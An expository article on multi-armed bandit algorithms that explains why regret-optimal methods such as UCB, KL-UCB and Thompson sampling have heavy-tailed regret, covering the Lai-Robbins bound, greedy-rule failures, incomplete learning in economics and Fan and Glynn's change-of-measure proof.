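# Heavy-tailed regret in bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms

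## Bandit problems, regret and the algorithms that minimise its average

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options without knowing their average payoffs at the start. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, but Thompson wrote the first paper on the subject, in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. A doctor choosing between two treatments learns about them by giving them to patients, and some patients get the worse treatment while she learns. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and sellers use them to set prices. The problem is also the simplest case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions.

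Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses over a run by not knowing the best option from the start. For decades, they mostly studied average regret. Since 2021, researchers have studied the distribution of regret and found that algorithms with the lowest possible average, including several textbook methods, have heavy-tailed regret. Most runs of these algorithms lose very little, but a few lose nearly as much as possible, and the probability of such a run falls only as a power of the run's length.

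### Arms, gaps and two kinds of regret

In the stochastic version of the problem there are K options, or arms, and T rounds; T is the horizon. Each arm has its own reward distribution, which stays the same throughout. In every round the algorithm picks one arm and receives an independent draw from that arm's distribution, and it gets no information about what the other arms would have paid. Write μ* for the highest mean reward among the arms and μᵢ for the mean of arm i. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ. If the algorithm plays arm i a total of Nᵢ(T) times, its regret is

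R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ Nᵢ(T).

The gaps are constants, but the counts depend on the rewards drawn and, for some algorithms, on internal randomness, so R(T) is a random variable. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem will usually give different values of R(T).

R(T) is strictly the pseudo-regret, because it counts each play at the arm's mean reward and ignores random variation around that mean. Realised regret is μ*T minus the rewards the algorithm collected. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) write realised regret as pseudo-regret minus the summed noise. They show that when the rewards scatter no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this sum exceeds x with probability at most exp(−x²/(2σ²T)). With σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 100 and exceeds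 1,000 with probability below exp(−50). The two measures can therefore differ considerably on an ordinary run, where the pseudo-regret may be well under 100, but they agree closely on a run that loses thousands, so the choice between them hardly matters for studying disastrous runs.

Terminology varies. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls R(T) the "realized regret", while Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, reserve "pseudo-regret" for its expectation. Regret can also be measured against a stricter benchmark, the arm that turned out best in hindsight. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, reward totals fluctuate by order √T, so no algorithm can keep its average regret against that benchmark below order √T. By contrast, average pseudo-regret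 can grow as slowly as log T (all logarithms here are natural).

### How much exploration a low average requires

That logarithm comes from a lower bound, and the lower bound rests on a measure of evidence. Suppose data come from a distribution P and an observer wants to rule out a rival Q. Each observation contributes the logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. The average contribution, when P is true, is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence from P to Q. For two Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and a common variance σ² it is

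(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²),

so halving the difference in means quadruples the number of samples needed. For a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli reward), the divergence from success rate p to success rate q is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that the number of plays of any worse arm must grow at least as fast as log T divided by the KL divergence from that arm's distribution to the best arm's. Formally, if d(μᵢ, μ*) is the divergence, the expected count E[Nᵢ(T)] divided by log T has a lower limit of at least 1/d(μᵢ, μ*). The theorem needs a condition, since an algorithm that always plays arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. The condition is consistency: on every problem in the class under study, expected regret must grow more slowly than any positive power of T. (Lai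 and Robbins themselves used the word "consistent" for something weaker, that the average reward per round approaches μ*.)

In outline, the proof compares a two-armed problem, in which the second arm is worse, with an altered problem in which the second arm's mean is just above the first's and everything else is the same. Only plays of the second arm help distinguish the two problems, and each provides roughly d(μ₂, μ*) of evidence. If the algorithm plays that arm only (1 − ε) log T / d(μ₂, μ*) times, the evidence totals about (1 − ε) log T, so the same sequence of rewards would occur in the altered problem with probability of about T^(−(1 − ε)). The second arm is the best one there, so playing it this rarely makes the regret proportional to T. Multiplying that regret by its probability gives an expected regret of order T^ε in the altered problem, so the algorithm is not consistent.

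Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm "optimized" if it attains the bound exactly, including the constant. Lai and Robbins called such an algorithm asymptotically efficient. An algorithm is always optimized for a particular class of reward distributions, such as Gaussian rewards with a known variance, and may not be optimized, or even consistent, for another class.

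### Rules for choosing an arm

The simplest rule, greedy choice, tries each arm a few times and then always plays the one with the highest average reward so far. If the best arm's first rewards are poor, the greedy rule may never play it again, and the chance of this does not shrink as T grows, so expected regret is linear in T. Longer initial trials help. Slivkins analyses a version that tries every arm N times and then plays the one with the highest average for the rest of the run. With N tuned to the horizon, its expected regret is at most of order T^(2/3) times a power of log T. The remaining rules do better because they adjust how long they explore based on the rewards they observe.

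UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002 for rewards between 0 and 1, belongs to a family of upper confidence bound algorithms that goes back to Lai and Robbins. In round t, it adds an exploration bonus of √(2 log t / n) to each arm's average reward, where n is the number of times it has played that arm, and plays the arm with the highest total. The bonus is large for rarely played arms and grows slowly while an arm goes unplayed. UCB1's expected regret is logarithmic, with a bound of 8 log T / Δ per worse arm plus a constant, but it does not attain the Lai-Robbins constant for bounded rewards.

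KL-UCB closes that difference by fitting the bonus to the shape of the reward distribution. Its index for an arm with average m after n plays is the highest mean the data have not yet ruled out, which is the largest q for which n · d(m, q) is at most about log t. Garivier and Cappé (2011) proved in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* that this rule attains the Lai-Robbins bound for Bernoulli rewards and improves on UCB's guarantee for all bounded rewards. The improvement can be large. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the pair in their first simulation, the Bernoulli divergence is about 0.044, which allows about 22 plays of the worse arm per unit of log T. Cappé and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* that ordinary UCB, even with its best constant, is KL-UCB with a quadratic divergence in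 place of the true one. That divergence is 2(0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.02 here, which raises the rate to 50.

For Gaussian rewards of variance 1, however, solving n(q − m)²/2 = log t gives q = m + √(2 log t / n), which is exactly UCB1's formula. UCB1's bonus is therefore optimized, to leading order, for these rewards, although it is larger than necessary for rewards between 0 and 1.

Thompson sampling, proposed in the 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean, starting from a prior and updating by Bayes' rule. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, adds no bonus, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Its probability of choosing an arm therefore equals the current posterior probability that the arm is best. Nearly eighty years later, Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first logarithmic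 regret bound for the method over a finite horizon. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, showed that it attains the Lai-Robbins rate with Bernoulli rewards and a uniform prior.

Successive elimination keeps a list of active arms and plays each of them once per pass. After every pass, it permanently removes any arm whose average plus bonus is below another arm's average minus bonus. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), its regret is larger than that of UCB and Thompson sampling by a constant factor, and it requires the horizon in advance, though restarting it with a doubled horizon each time removes this requirement.

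### A fixed problem and the hardest problem

The logarithmic guarantees hold for a problem whose gaps stay fixed as T goes to infinity. At a given T, a bound like log T / Δ becomes useless as Δ shrinks to zero. But playing an arm with gap Δ in every round gives a regret of only TΔ. With two arms, these two bounds are equal at a gap of about √(log T / T), where each is of order √(T log T). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this argument to obtain a bound for UCB that holds whatever the gaps are. For K arms it is of order √(KT log T). Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved the same order for Thompson sampling in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*. On the hardest problem for each horizon, every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(KT), so both bounds are within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

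For two Gaussian arms with unit variance and T = 10,000, the hard gap by this calculation is about 0.043, and always playing the worse arm would give a regret of about 430. This gap is hard because a larger one is easier to detect and a smaller one adds less regret if the algorithm misses it.

An algorithm is worst-case optimal if its expected regret on the hardest problem is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. (Simchi-Levi and colleagues use a slightly looser version, which allows regret that grows more slowly than T^a for every a > 1/2.) UCB and successive elimination, suitably tuned, are both worst-case optimal and consistent. Both guarantees concern average regret, but they place different demands on exploration. Consistency requires very small regret on each fixed problem when T is large, whereas worst-case optimality allows regret of order √T even on an easy problem.

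### Heavy and light tails

The tail of the regret is the probability that R(T) exceeds x, for large x. Fan and Glynn say that the regret has tail exponent −κ if this probability behaves like x^(−κ) on a logarithmic scale, for all x between a small power of T and some fixed fraction of T. An exponent closer to zero means a heavier tail. When the exponent is −1, the tail resembles that of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. It is called a truncated Cauchy tail because regret has a ceiling proportional to T.

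Logarithmic average regret limits the probability of large regret. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds cT is at most the expected regret divided by cT, which is of order log T / T. If this probability decays as a power of T, the exponent is therefore at most −1. But a logarithmic average still allows regret of order T with probability 1/T, because this adds only a constant to the average, which is negligible compared with log T.

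Simchi-Levi and colleagues distinguish heavy-tailed from light-tailed regret by the probability of linear regret, meaning regret above some fixed fraction of T. An algorithm has light-tailed regret if this probability, on the worst problem in the class, falls at least as fast as exp(−C·T^β) for some positive C and β. Otherwise its regret is heavy-tailed. This definition of a light tail is weaker than the usual one in probability theory, which requires the tail to fall at least exponentially, so a probability of exp(−√T) counts as light for a bandit algorithm but would count as heavy elsewhere. In practice, the important distinction is between probabilities like this and those that fall as a power of T. At T = 10,000, with constants set to one, exp(−√T) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while 1/T is 10⁻⁴.

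Regret can be heavy-tailed even when rewards are not, because the extreme losses come from the algorithm's choices. In their results on regret, Simchi-Levi and colleagues assume noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian, and Fan and Glynn find a tail exponent of −1 with Gaussian arms and also with certain rewards bounded between 0 and 1. A separate literature covers arms that occasionally give very large rewards, for which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe UCB variants with more robust estimates of the mean.

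### Thirty-seven or five thousand

For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the KL divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 and log 10,000 is about 9.21. The Lai-Robbins rate therefore gives 9.21/0.125, or about 74 plays of the worse arm. Each play adds 0.5 to the regret, for a total of about 37. The bound applies in the limit of large T, so at 10,000 rounds this figure is a rough guide to the size of the regret. A run that gets stuck on the worse arm almost from the start has a regret of about 5,000.

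The second figure is far outside the ordinary variation between runs. Fan and Glynn cite their earlier central limit theorem, which shows that the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling on such a problem is approximately normal, with variance 8 log T / Δ². Here that gives a standard deviation of about 17, so a typical run loses somewhere between 20 and 54. A loss of 5,000 is nearly 290 standard deviations from the mean, and its probability under the normal approximation is practically zero.

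The average is no better a guide to how often an algorithm fails. If it equals 37, Markov's inequality implies that at most 7 runs in 1,000 lose 5,000, but there may be none. If one run in 10,000 got stuck and lost that much, it would add 0.5 to the average; one in a million would add 0.005. A reader could not tell these two cases apart from a published expected regret, though the algorithm fails a hundred times as often in the first. Garivier and Cappé warned in 2011 that regret is "very poorly concentrated around its expectation", and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi noted a year later that UCB has a polynomial probability of regret of order T. Fan and Glynn later proved that for every optimized algorithm on Gaussian arms, this probability falls roughly as 1/T and no faster.

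## How a run settles on the wrong arm

A disastrous run usually begins with a few poor rewards from the best arm. The algorithm lowers its estimate of that arm and plays it less, so it collects little evidence to correct the estimate. Greedy choice, explore-then-commit and KL-UCB can all fail in this way, but the amount of bad luck required differs between them, and it determines how the probability of failure depends on the horizon.

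### One bad draw under greedy choice

Suppose two Bernoulli arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the greedy rule plays each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm fails and the worse arm succeeds, so their averages are 0 and 1. The rule then plays the worse arm. That arm's average drifts down towards 0.5 but stays above 0 because it includes at least one success, so the rule never plays the better arm again.

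At least one run in five therefore loses 0.1 per round until the end. With T = 10,000, such a run has a regret of about 1,000, so expected regret is at least 200. An algorithm that achieved the Lai-Robbins rate would play the worse arm about 450 times, for a regret of 45. The probability of 0.2 is the same for every T, so expected regret grows linearly with T. According to Keskin and Zeevi (2017), *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Robbins noticed the problem in 1952 and proposed departing from the greedy rule on a schedule fixed in advance.

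More initial data reduces the risk that the greedy rule gets stuck on the worse arm, but does not eliminate it. If each arm starts with 100 samples, the better arm fails every time with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁰. But the rule also gets stuck if the better arm's average merely starts below the worse arm's and the worse arm's average never falls below that starting value. By the normal approximation, the better arm is behind after 100 samples each in about 7% of runs, and some of those never recover.

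In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved a general lower bound on the probability that the greedy rule never plays the better of two Bernoulli arms after the initial samples. The bound applies when the success rates are not too close to 0 or 1. If each arm starts with N₀ samples and the gap Δ between the success rates is at most of order 1/√N₀, this probability is at least of order 1/√N₀. For larger gaps, the bound has an extra factor that falls exponentially in N₀Δ². They knew of no earlier general result on the failure of greedy choice, apart from the easy case in which every initial sample of the better arm fails.

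### A trial period before committing

Explore-then-commit is the version with a longer initial trial, here of m plays per arm, after which the choice is final. For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, the difference between the averages after the trial is normal, with mean Δ and variance 2/m. The worse arm wins the trial with a probability of about exp(−mΔ²/4), and expected regret is

mΔ + (T − 2m)Δ · P(the worse arm wins).

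To keep the second term bounded as T grows, the probability has to be about 1/T, which requires m to be about 4 log T / Δ². With a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, this is 147 plays of each arm. An ordinary run then has a regret of about 74, twice the Lai-Robbins figure of 37 for the same problem, and a run that commits to the worse arm has a regret of about 4,900. (The exact normal probability of this is about 9 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000, because the exponential formula leaves out a factor of order 1/√(log T). That factor does not change the power of T.)

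A trial of c log T plays per arm picks the wrong arm with probability about T^(−cΔ²/4). Doubling the length of the trial squares this probability and doubles the regret of an ordinary run, but as long as the trial is of order log T, the probability of linear regret falls only as a power of T. A trial of T^(2/3) plays per arm would reduce it to about exp(−T^(2/3)Δ²/4), but every run would then have regret of order T^(2/3).

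The right value of m also depends on the gap, which the experimenter does not know. If the gap is 0.25 and she still uses 147 plays, the worse arm wins 1.6% of the time. If she keeps the number of plays at the same multiple of log T, that probability falls only about as fast as T^(−1/4), so expected regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) and the algorithm is not consistent.

### Thirteen failures under KL-UCB

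KL-UCB has no fixed trial phase and never permanently stops playing an arm, because the index of an unplayed arm keeps rising with log t. Even so, a short streak of low rewards from the best arm can prevent it from playing that arm for most of a run.

Take the Bernoulli arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 again. If the better arm fails in its first m plays, its average is 0, and the divergence d(0, q) in KL-UCB's index is simply −log(1 − q). Setting −m log(1 − q) equal to log t gives an index of

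1 − t^(−1/m).

Meanwhile, the algorithm plays the worse arm in nearly every round, and that arm's index settles slightly above its true mean of 0.5. The better arm gets another turn when its own index reaches this level, at about t = 2^m. After five failures, for example, its index is 0.37 in round 10 and reaches 0.5 in round 32. If it fails again then, it has to wait until about round 64. (The real waits are somewhat longer, because the worse arm's index still includes a small bonus.)

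Each further failure thus doubles the wait and multiplies the probability of the streak by 0.4. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and keep the better arm out until about round 1,000. Thirteen have a probability of about 7 in a million and keep it out until about round 8,200, which is most of a 10,000-round run. In general a wait of x rounds takes log₂ x failures, so

P(wait > x) ≈ 0.4^(log₂ x) = x^(log 0.4 / log 2) ≈ x^(−1.32).

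Regret during the wait is 0.1 per round, so it has the same tail exponent of −1.32.

This calculation covers only an unbroken streak of failures. The better arm could instead do moderately badly over more plays. If it succeeds 20% of the time, it must be played about 48 times, rather than 13, before the algorithm stops playing it for 10,000 rounds, and such a record is less than one-fortieth as likely as the streak. Fan and Glynn prove that no other way of settling on the wrong arm changes the exponent. For KL-UCB on two Bernoulli arms with success rates p₁ > p₂, the probability of more than x plays of the worse arm falls as x to the power −log(1 − p₁)/log(1 − p₂), which is −1.32 here.

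### Why bad luck on the best arm is enough

A run could also settle on the wrong arm because the worse arm's rewards are unusually high. In explore-then-commit, this matters as much as unusually low rewards from the better arm. When the worse arm wins the trial, the most likely reason is that its average was Δ/2 too high and the better arm's was Δ/2 too low, since one average moving by the full Δ is much less probable. The algorithm ignores rewards after the trial, so the worse arm's luck has to last for only m plays.

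KL-UCB keeps updating its estimates, so overestimating the worse arm has a very different effect from underestimating the better one. If it overestimates the worse arm, it plays that arm, and the new rewards bring the estimate down. The overestimate can last for the whole run only if the arm's rewards keep averaging above its true mean. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and T = 10,000, the worse arm would have to average about 0.6 over nearly 10,000 plays, which has a probability of roughly exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷.

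An underestimate of the best arm has no such correction, because the algorithm responds by playing the arm less. Fan and Glynn explain the difference by the number of unusual rewards a bad run needs. Overestimation requires a number of unusually high rewards proportional to T, so its probability falls exponentially in T. Underestimation requires a number of unusually low rewards proportional only to log T, so its probability falls as exp(−C log T), which equals T^(−C).

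Researchers had described this scenario informally since at least 2009. Fan and Glynn proved that it accounts for large regret in every optimized algorithm, and that in such runs the averages of the worse arms are close to their true means. The data from a failed run would therefore look normal. In the Bernoulli example, one arm would have about 13 failures and the other thousands of rewards averaging 0.5, much as if the first arm really were poor.

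### Incomplete learning in economics and control

Economists studied the same kind of failure decades earlier and called it incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how well a product will sell at different prices. According to Keskin and Zeevi's summary of his result, a seller who discounts future profits and follows the optimal Bayesian policy has a positive probability of never identifying the best price.

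Giving up can be optimal for this seller because discounting limits the value of information. If each customer's profit counts for 5% less than the previous customer's, all future customers together are worth about 20 of today's. Finding a price that earns Δ more per customer is worth at most about 20Δ, and after enough poor sales at that price, another trial costs more than it is likely to return. When a bandit algorithm is judged by regret over T rounds, finding the better arm is worth up to TΔ. This value grows with T, so a consistent algorithm has to keep returning to an arm that looks bad.

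Keskin and Zeevi studied certainty-equivalence control, in which a decision maker estimates an unknown parameter and then acts as if the estimate were exact. This is the greedy rule for problems with a continuous range of actions. In their main model, the decision maker chooses a control x and observes θx plus noise, where θ is the unknown parameter. For example, x could be the dose a physician sets or the price a seller charges.

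In Keskin and Zeevi's first example, θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the decision maker always sets x to her current estimate minus 1. If her estimate is exactly 1, x is 0 and the response is pure noise. Nothing she observes can then change the estimate, so it stays at 1. Keskin and Zeevi simulated 2,000 runs, and the estimate converged to 1 in 20% of them. When they extended the runs from 10,000 to 30,000 periods, it was still there in the same 20%.

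An estimate can converge to 1 without ever equaling it. As it approaches 1, the controls shrink and each response contains less information about θ, so the next estimate moves less. Keskin and Zeevi measure the accumulated information by the sum of the squared controls. They prove that the estimate converges to the true θ if this sum grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if it stays finite. Unless θ itself equals the uninformative value, the second outcome has positive probability for every smooth, strictly monotone control rule whose slope stays between two positive bounds in absolute value.

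They also found ways to avoid this without deliberate exploration. If the decision maker knows in advance that θ lies in a range that excludes the uninformative value, the estimate always converges to the truth. A changing environment does not always help, even though it generates fresh evidence. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ move back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, in 20% of runs the estimate still converged to 1. Learning recovered when θ drifted away from the uninformative value fast enough, or when the decision maker estimated θ from a limited, adaptively chosen window of past data.

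### Customers who do not explore

Online reviews create a similar problem without any central algorithm. Each customer reads the earlier reviews, picks a product and leaves a review. She has no reason to try a doubtful product for the benefit of later customers. If every customer picks the product with the highest average rating, the customers together carry out the greedy rule.

Banihashem and colleagues allow for a wider range of behaviour. A customer may value a product with n reviews anywhere within √(η/n) of its average rating, where η measures how far customers can stray from the data. Optimists use the top of this range and pessimists the bottom. With enough initial reviews and a small gap between two products, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better one is at least of order √((1 + η)/N₀) · exp(−Cη), where N₀ is the number of initial reviews and C is a constant. If η is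 fixed, regret grows linearly with the number of customers.

UCB1 fits this description with η = 2 log t, since its bonus is √(2 log t / n). The corresponding failure probability, exp(−C log T), is again a power of T. Banihashem and colleagues use this comparison to explain that UCB1's optimism has to grow with the horizon because any fixed confidence width gives a fixed probability of failure. Their bound is close to the best possible, since regret on a fixed problem is at most of order T · exp(−cη) + η, for another constant c, if all customers are optimists.

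If only a fraction q of the customers are optimists, the second term becomes η/q and the first keeps the same form, so a few optimists can do most of the exploring for everyone else. Pessimism gives no protection, because when the initial data are sufficient and the gap is small, pessimists of any degree have a failure probability of at least the same order as customers who go by the average.

A customer who expects to come back has some reason to experiment for her own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give each person a fixed number of consecutive choices between two Bernoulli arms, with a small penalty for each try and the option to skip. Everyone starts from the same prior, sees all previous results and makes the best plan for her own episode. For any fixed episode length, the group still abandons the better arm with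 positive probability, and its regret averaged over the prior grows linearly.

Their result relies on random rewards. If the two payoffs were fixed, and each person made two choices and cared only about the better outcome, the first person would try both arms and show everyone which one is better.

### When greedy choice does learn

The greedy rule works when playing a worse arm provides evidence about the better one. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens for problems with a known, finite set of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a mean reward to every arm. Their greedy rule finds the reward function that best fits the data by least squares and plays that function's best arm.

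Suppose someone knows that two arms' success rates add up to 1.1 but does not know which arm is better. After enough plays of the worse arm, she can tell that its rate is 0.5, so the other arm's must be 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues call such a problem self-identifiable, because knowing the mean reward of any worse arm is enough to establish that it is worse. They prove that the greedy rule has at most logarithmic expected regret on such problems, whatever data it starts with. They also note that these problems are easy, because any algorithm does well if it stops playing an arm once the data show it is worse.

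Without the known total, the other arm could have a success rate of 0.4, which would make the arm at 0.5 the best one. Playing the arm at 0.5 gives the same distribution of results in both cases, so data from it cannot distinguish them. Slivkins and colleagues call the false alternative a decoy. They prove that if a decoy exists and the greedy rule starts with one sample per arm, it has a positive probability of playing the wrong arm forever. Their lower bound on this probability can be extremely small, but it does not fall as T grows, so expected regret is linear in T.

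A bandit problem can have decoys even when the rewards of all its arms follow a shared formula. In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector, and its mean reward is the dot product of that vector with an unknown vector θ. Take the four arms (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with θ = (0.5, 0.2). The best arm is (1, 1), with a mean of 0.7, and (1, −1) has a mean of 0.3. If θ were (0.2, −0.1), (1, −1) would still have a mean of 0.3, but it would be the best arm, and (1, 1) would have a mean of only 0.1. A greedy rule that plays only (1, −1) cannot tell these two values of θ apart. Slivkins and colleagues find that almost all linear bandits have decoys, as do almost all problems in which rewards are polynomial in the arm or vary smoothly between similar arms.

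Varied contexts can remove the decoys. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm receives information before each choice, such as a patient's age and test results. In the linear version, every arm has a feature vector that depends on this information. Suppose these vectors vary independently across arms, and each arm's vectors span the whole space. Then the arms that any fixed rule chooses will together reveal every component of θ, so the greedy rule learns about all the arms from the ones it plays. Very small variation is enough in principle, though it slows learning. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which random noise of standard deviation σ in the features gives the greedy rule regret of order √T/σ, up to logarithmic factors.

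The condition fails if an arm has a feature that no other arm shares. A new drug might work through a mechanism unrelated to that of any existing treatment, so results from existing treatments would contain no information about it. If its first results are poor, a greedy physician may never use it again, however varied her patients are. Diversity also does not help when the only known structure is that similar patients respond similarly to similar treatments. Almost every such problem has a decoy, because results in one region give little information about distant ones.

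Greedy choice can also succeed when there are very many good arms. Slivkins and colleagues cite results showing that its regret grows more slowly than T when there are far more than √T arms and their means are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy choice still abandons good arms after early bad luck, but others nearly as good remain.

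## Why the lowest expected regret forces a heavy tail

Greedy choice abandons the best arm with a probability that does not shrink as the run gets longer, while KL-UCB reduces that probability to a negative power of the horizon. Fan and Glynn proved that, for Gaussian rewards and many other continuous distributions, no algorithm can make such failures rarer than KL-UCB does without raising its average regret. An algorithm optimized for such rewards plays the second-best arm more than x times with a probability of about 1/x.

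The exact statement concerns logarithms. If N₂(T) is the number of plays of the second-best arm, then

log P(N₂(T) > x) / log x → −1 as T → ∞,

uniformly for x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, where γ can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. With two arms, regret is N₂(T) times the gap, and a constant factor does not change the exponent, so regret has a truncated Cauchy tail. This is true on every problem in the class, whether the gap is large or small. It is also true of every optimized algorithm, including any that nobody has invented yet.

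In 2009, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári proved an upper bound on the regret tail for a version of UCB, and their bound fell as a power of x. An upper bound cannot show that a tail is heavy, because the true probability might be far smaller. Fan and Glynn proved the necessary lower bound in a paper they posted in 2021 and published in *Operations Research* in 2025.

An optimized algorithm has a heavy regret tail because it has to do well on every problem in its class. When an arm's mean is far below the best, the algorithm plays it only the few times the Lai-Robbins rate allows. If the arm is actually the best one but its first few rewards happen to be just as poor, the algorithm has the same data, so it makes the same choices and stops playing the arm.

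### Two problems with the same data

Take two Gaussian arms with variance 1, where arm 1 has mean 0.5 and arm 2 has mean 0. Fan and Glynn compare this problem with an altered one in which arm 1 has a mean z below 0 and arm 2 is unchanged, so arm 2 is the best arm. Let z be −1 at first.

A run is a sequence of choices and rewards. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the algorithm makes each choice, given everything so far, and the probability density of each reward. The choice probabilities depend on the history of the run and not on the true means, so they are the same in both problems. The densities of arm 2's rewards are the same too. If we divide the run's probability in the original problem by its probability in the altered one, only the rewards from arm 1 remain:

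L = ∏ p₀.₅(X) / p_z(X),

where the product is over arm 1's rewards X, and p₀.₅ and p_z are the Gaussian densities with means 0.5 and z.

This likelihood ratio converts probabilities in one problem into probabilities in the other. For any fraction a below 1,

P(N₂(T) > aT) = Ẽ[L; N₂(T) > aT],

where Ẽ means an average over runs of the altered problem, counting only those with more than aT plays of arm 2. Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It is useful here because a run that plays arm 2 nearly all the time is a rare failure in the original problem but perfectly ordinary in the altered one.

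In the altered problem, arm 1 is the worse arm, and the divergence from its distribution to arm 2's is 1²/2 = 0.5. In an ordinary run, an optimized algorithm therefore plays arm 1 about log T / 0.5 = 2 log T times, or about 18 times when T = 10,000, and plays arm 2 in all the other rounds.

Each of those plays lowers the likelihood ratio L on average, because rewards that average −1 fit a mean of −1 better than a mean of 0.5. The average drop in log L per play is the divergence from the altered arm to the original one, (1.5)²/2 = 1.125. Over 2 log T plays, log L falls to about −2.25 log T, so L is about T^(−2.25). Since nearly all runs of the altered problem are like this, the probability of more than aT plays of arm 2 in the original problem is at least about T^(−2.25). At T = 10,000 this bound is one in a billion, roughly the chance that 18 rewards from an arm with mean 0.5 average −1.

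To make the argument rigorous, Fan and Glynn keep only the runs in which the number of plays of arm 1 and the average change in log L are both close to these values. The total probability of these runs approaches 1 in the altered problem. Because L is never negative, leaving out the other runs cannot increase the average of L, so the remaining runs still give a valid lower bound.

If we instead raise arm 2's mean above 0.5, which corresponds to overestimating the worse arm, the bound is no better than exp(−1,250) at T = 10,000.

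### From an average count to a typical count

The argument so far is incomplete because the definition of an optimized algorithm fixes only the expected number of plays of a worse arm, while the proof depends on the number in almost every run. An average of 2 log T could in principle come from many runs with very few plays and a few runs with very many.

For a consistent algorithm, runs with far fewer plays of arm 1 than the Lai-Robbins number must become rare as T grows. Suppose instead that the number of plays were below (1 − ε) times the Lai-Robbins number in a fixed share of runs. By the argument behind the Lai-Robbins bound, the algorithm would then play arm 1 too rarely in a third problem, where arm 1 is slightly better than arm 2. Its expected regret there would grow as a power of T, which consistency rules out.

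Play counts well above the Lai-Robbins number must also become rare, because there are too few low counts to offset them in the average. If one run in ten had twice the Lai-Robbins number and the rest had at least that number, the average would be at least 10% too high and the algorithm would not be optimized. So the number of plays of a worse arm, divided by log T, converges in probability to the Lai-Robbins constant. Fan and Glynn base their whole lower bound on this law of large numbers for plays.

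### Lowering the altered mean

The mean of −1 was an arbitrary choice. Any z below 0 gives a valid lower bound, so we can look for the one that gives the largest probability. For a general z, an optimized algorithm plays arm 1 about 2 log T / z² times in the altered problem, and each play lowers log L by (0.5 − z)²/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of

−(0.5 − z)² / z².

| Altered mean of arm 1 | Plays of arm 1 | Fall in log L per play | Exponent of T |
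|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 log T | 1.125 | −2.25 |
| −5 | 0.08 log T | 15.125 | −1.21 |
| −50 | 0.0008 log T | 1,275.125 | −1.02 |

Each row describes one way the original problem can go wrong. Arm 1 is more likely to do extremely badly over very few plays than fairly badly over many. As z goes to minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1.

The limit is −1 because, in every row, the algorithm stops playing arm 1 once the arm's rewards provide about log T of evidence that its mean is z rather than 0, the mean of arm 2. If arm 1's mean were 0, such misleading rewards would occur with a probability of about 1/T. They are less likely under arm 1's true mean of 0.5, but an average of −50 is almost as far from 0 as from 0.5, so the difference between the two means hardly matters.

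For the same reason, a larger gap does not improve the exponent. If arm 1 had a mean of 5, an altered mean of −50 would give an exponent of −1.21, and −500 would give −1.02.

For other reward distributions, the corresponding ratio is the divergence from the altered arm to the true best arm divided by the divergence from the altered arm to the second-best arm. Fan and Glynn call a family of distributions discrimination equivalent if, for every pair of means, the altered mean can be chosen to bring this ratio as close to 1 as desired. The Gaussian family and most other continuous families have this property, but the Bernoulli family does not, and regret with Bernoulli rewards has a somewhat lighter tail.

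### Why the tail is no heavier

Markov's inequality gives the matching upper bound, as it did for linear regret. For an arm with a gap of 0.5, it bounds the probability of more than x plays by about 8 log T / x, and the factor of 8 log T does not affect the exponent when x is at least T^γ. So, as measured by the exponent, an optimized algorithm for Gaussian rewards has the heaviest tail that logarithmic expected regret allows.

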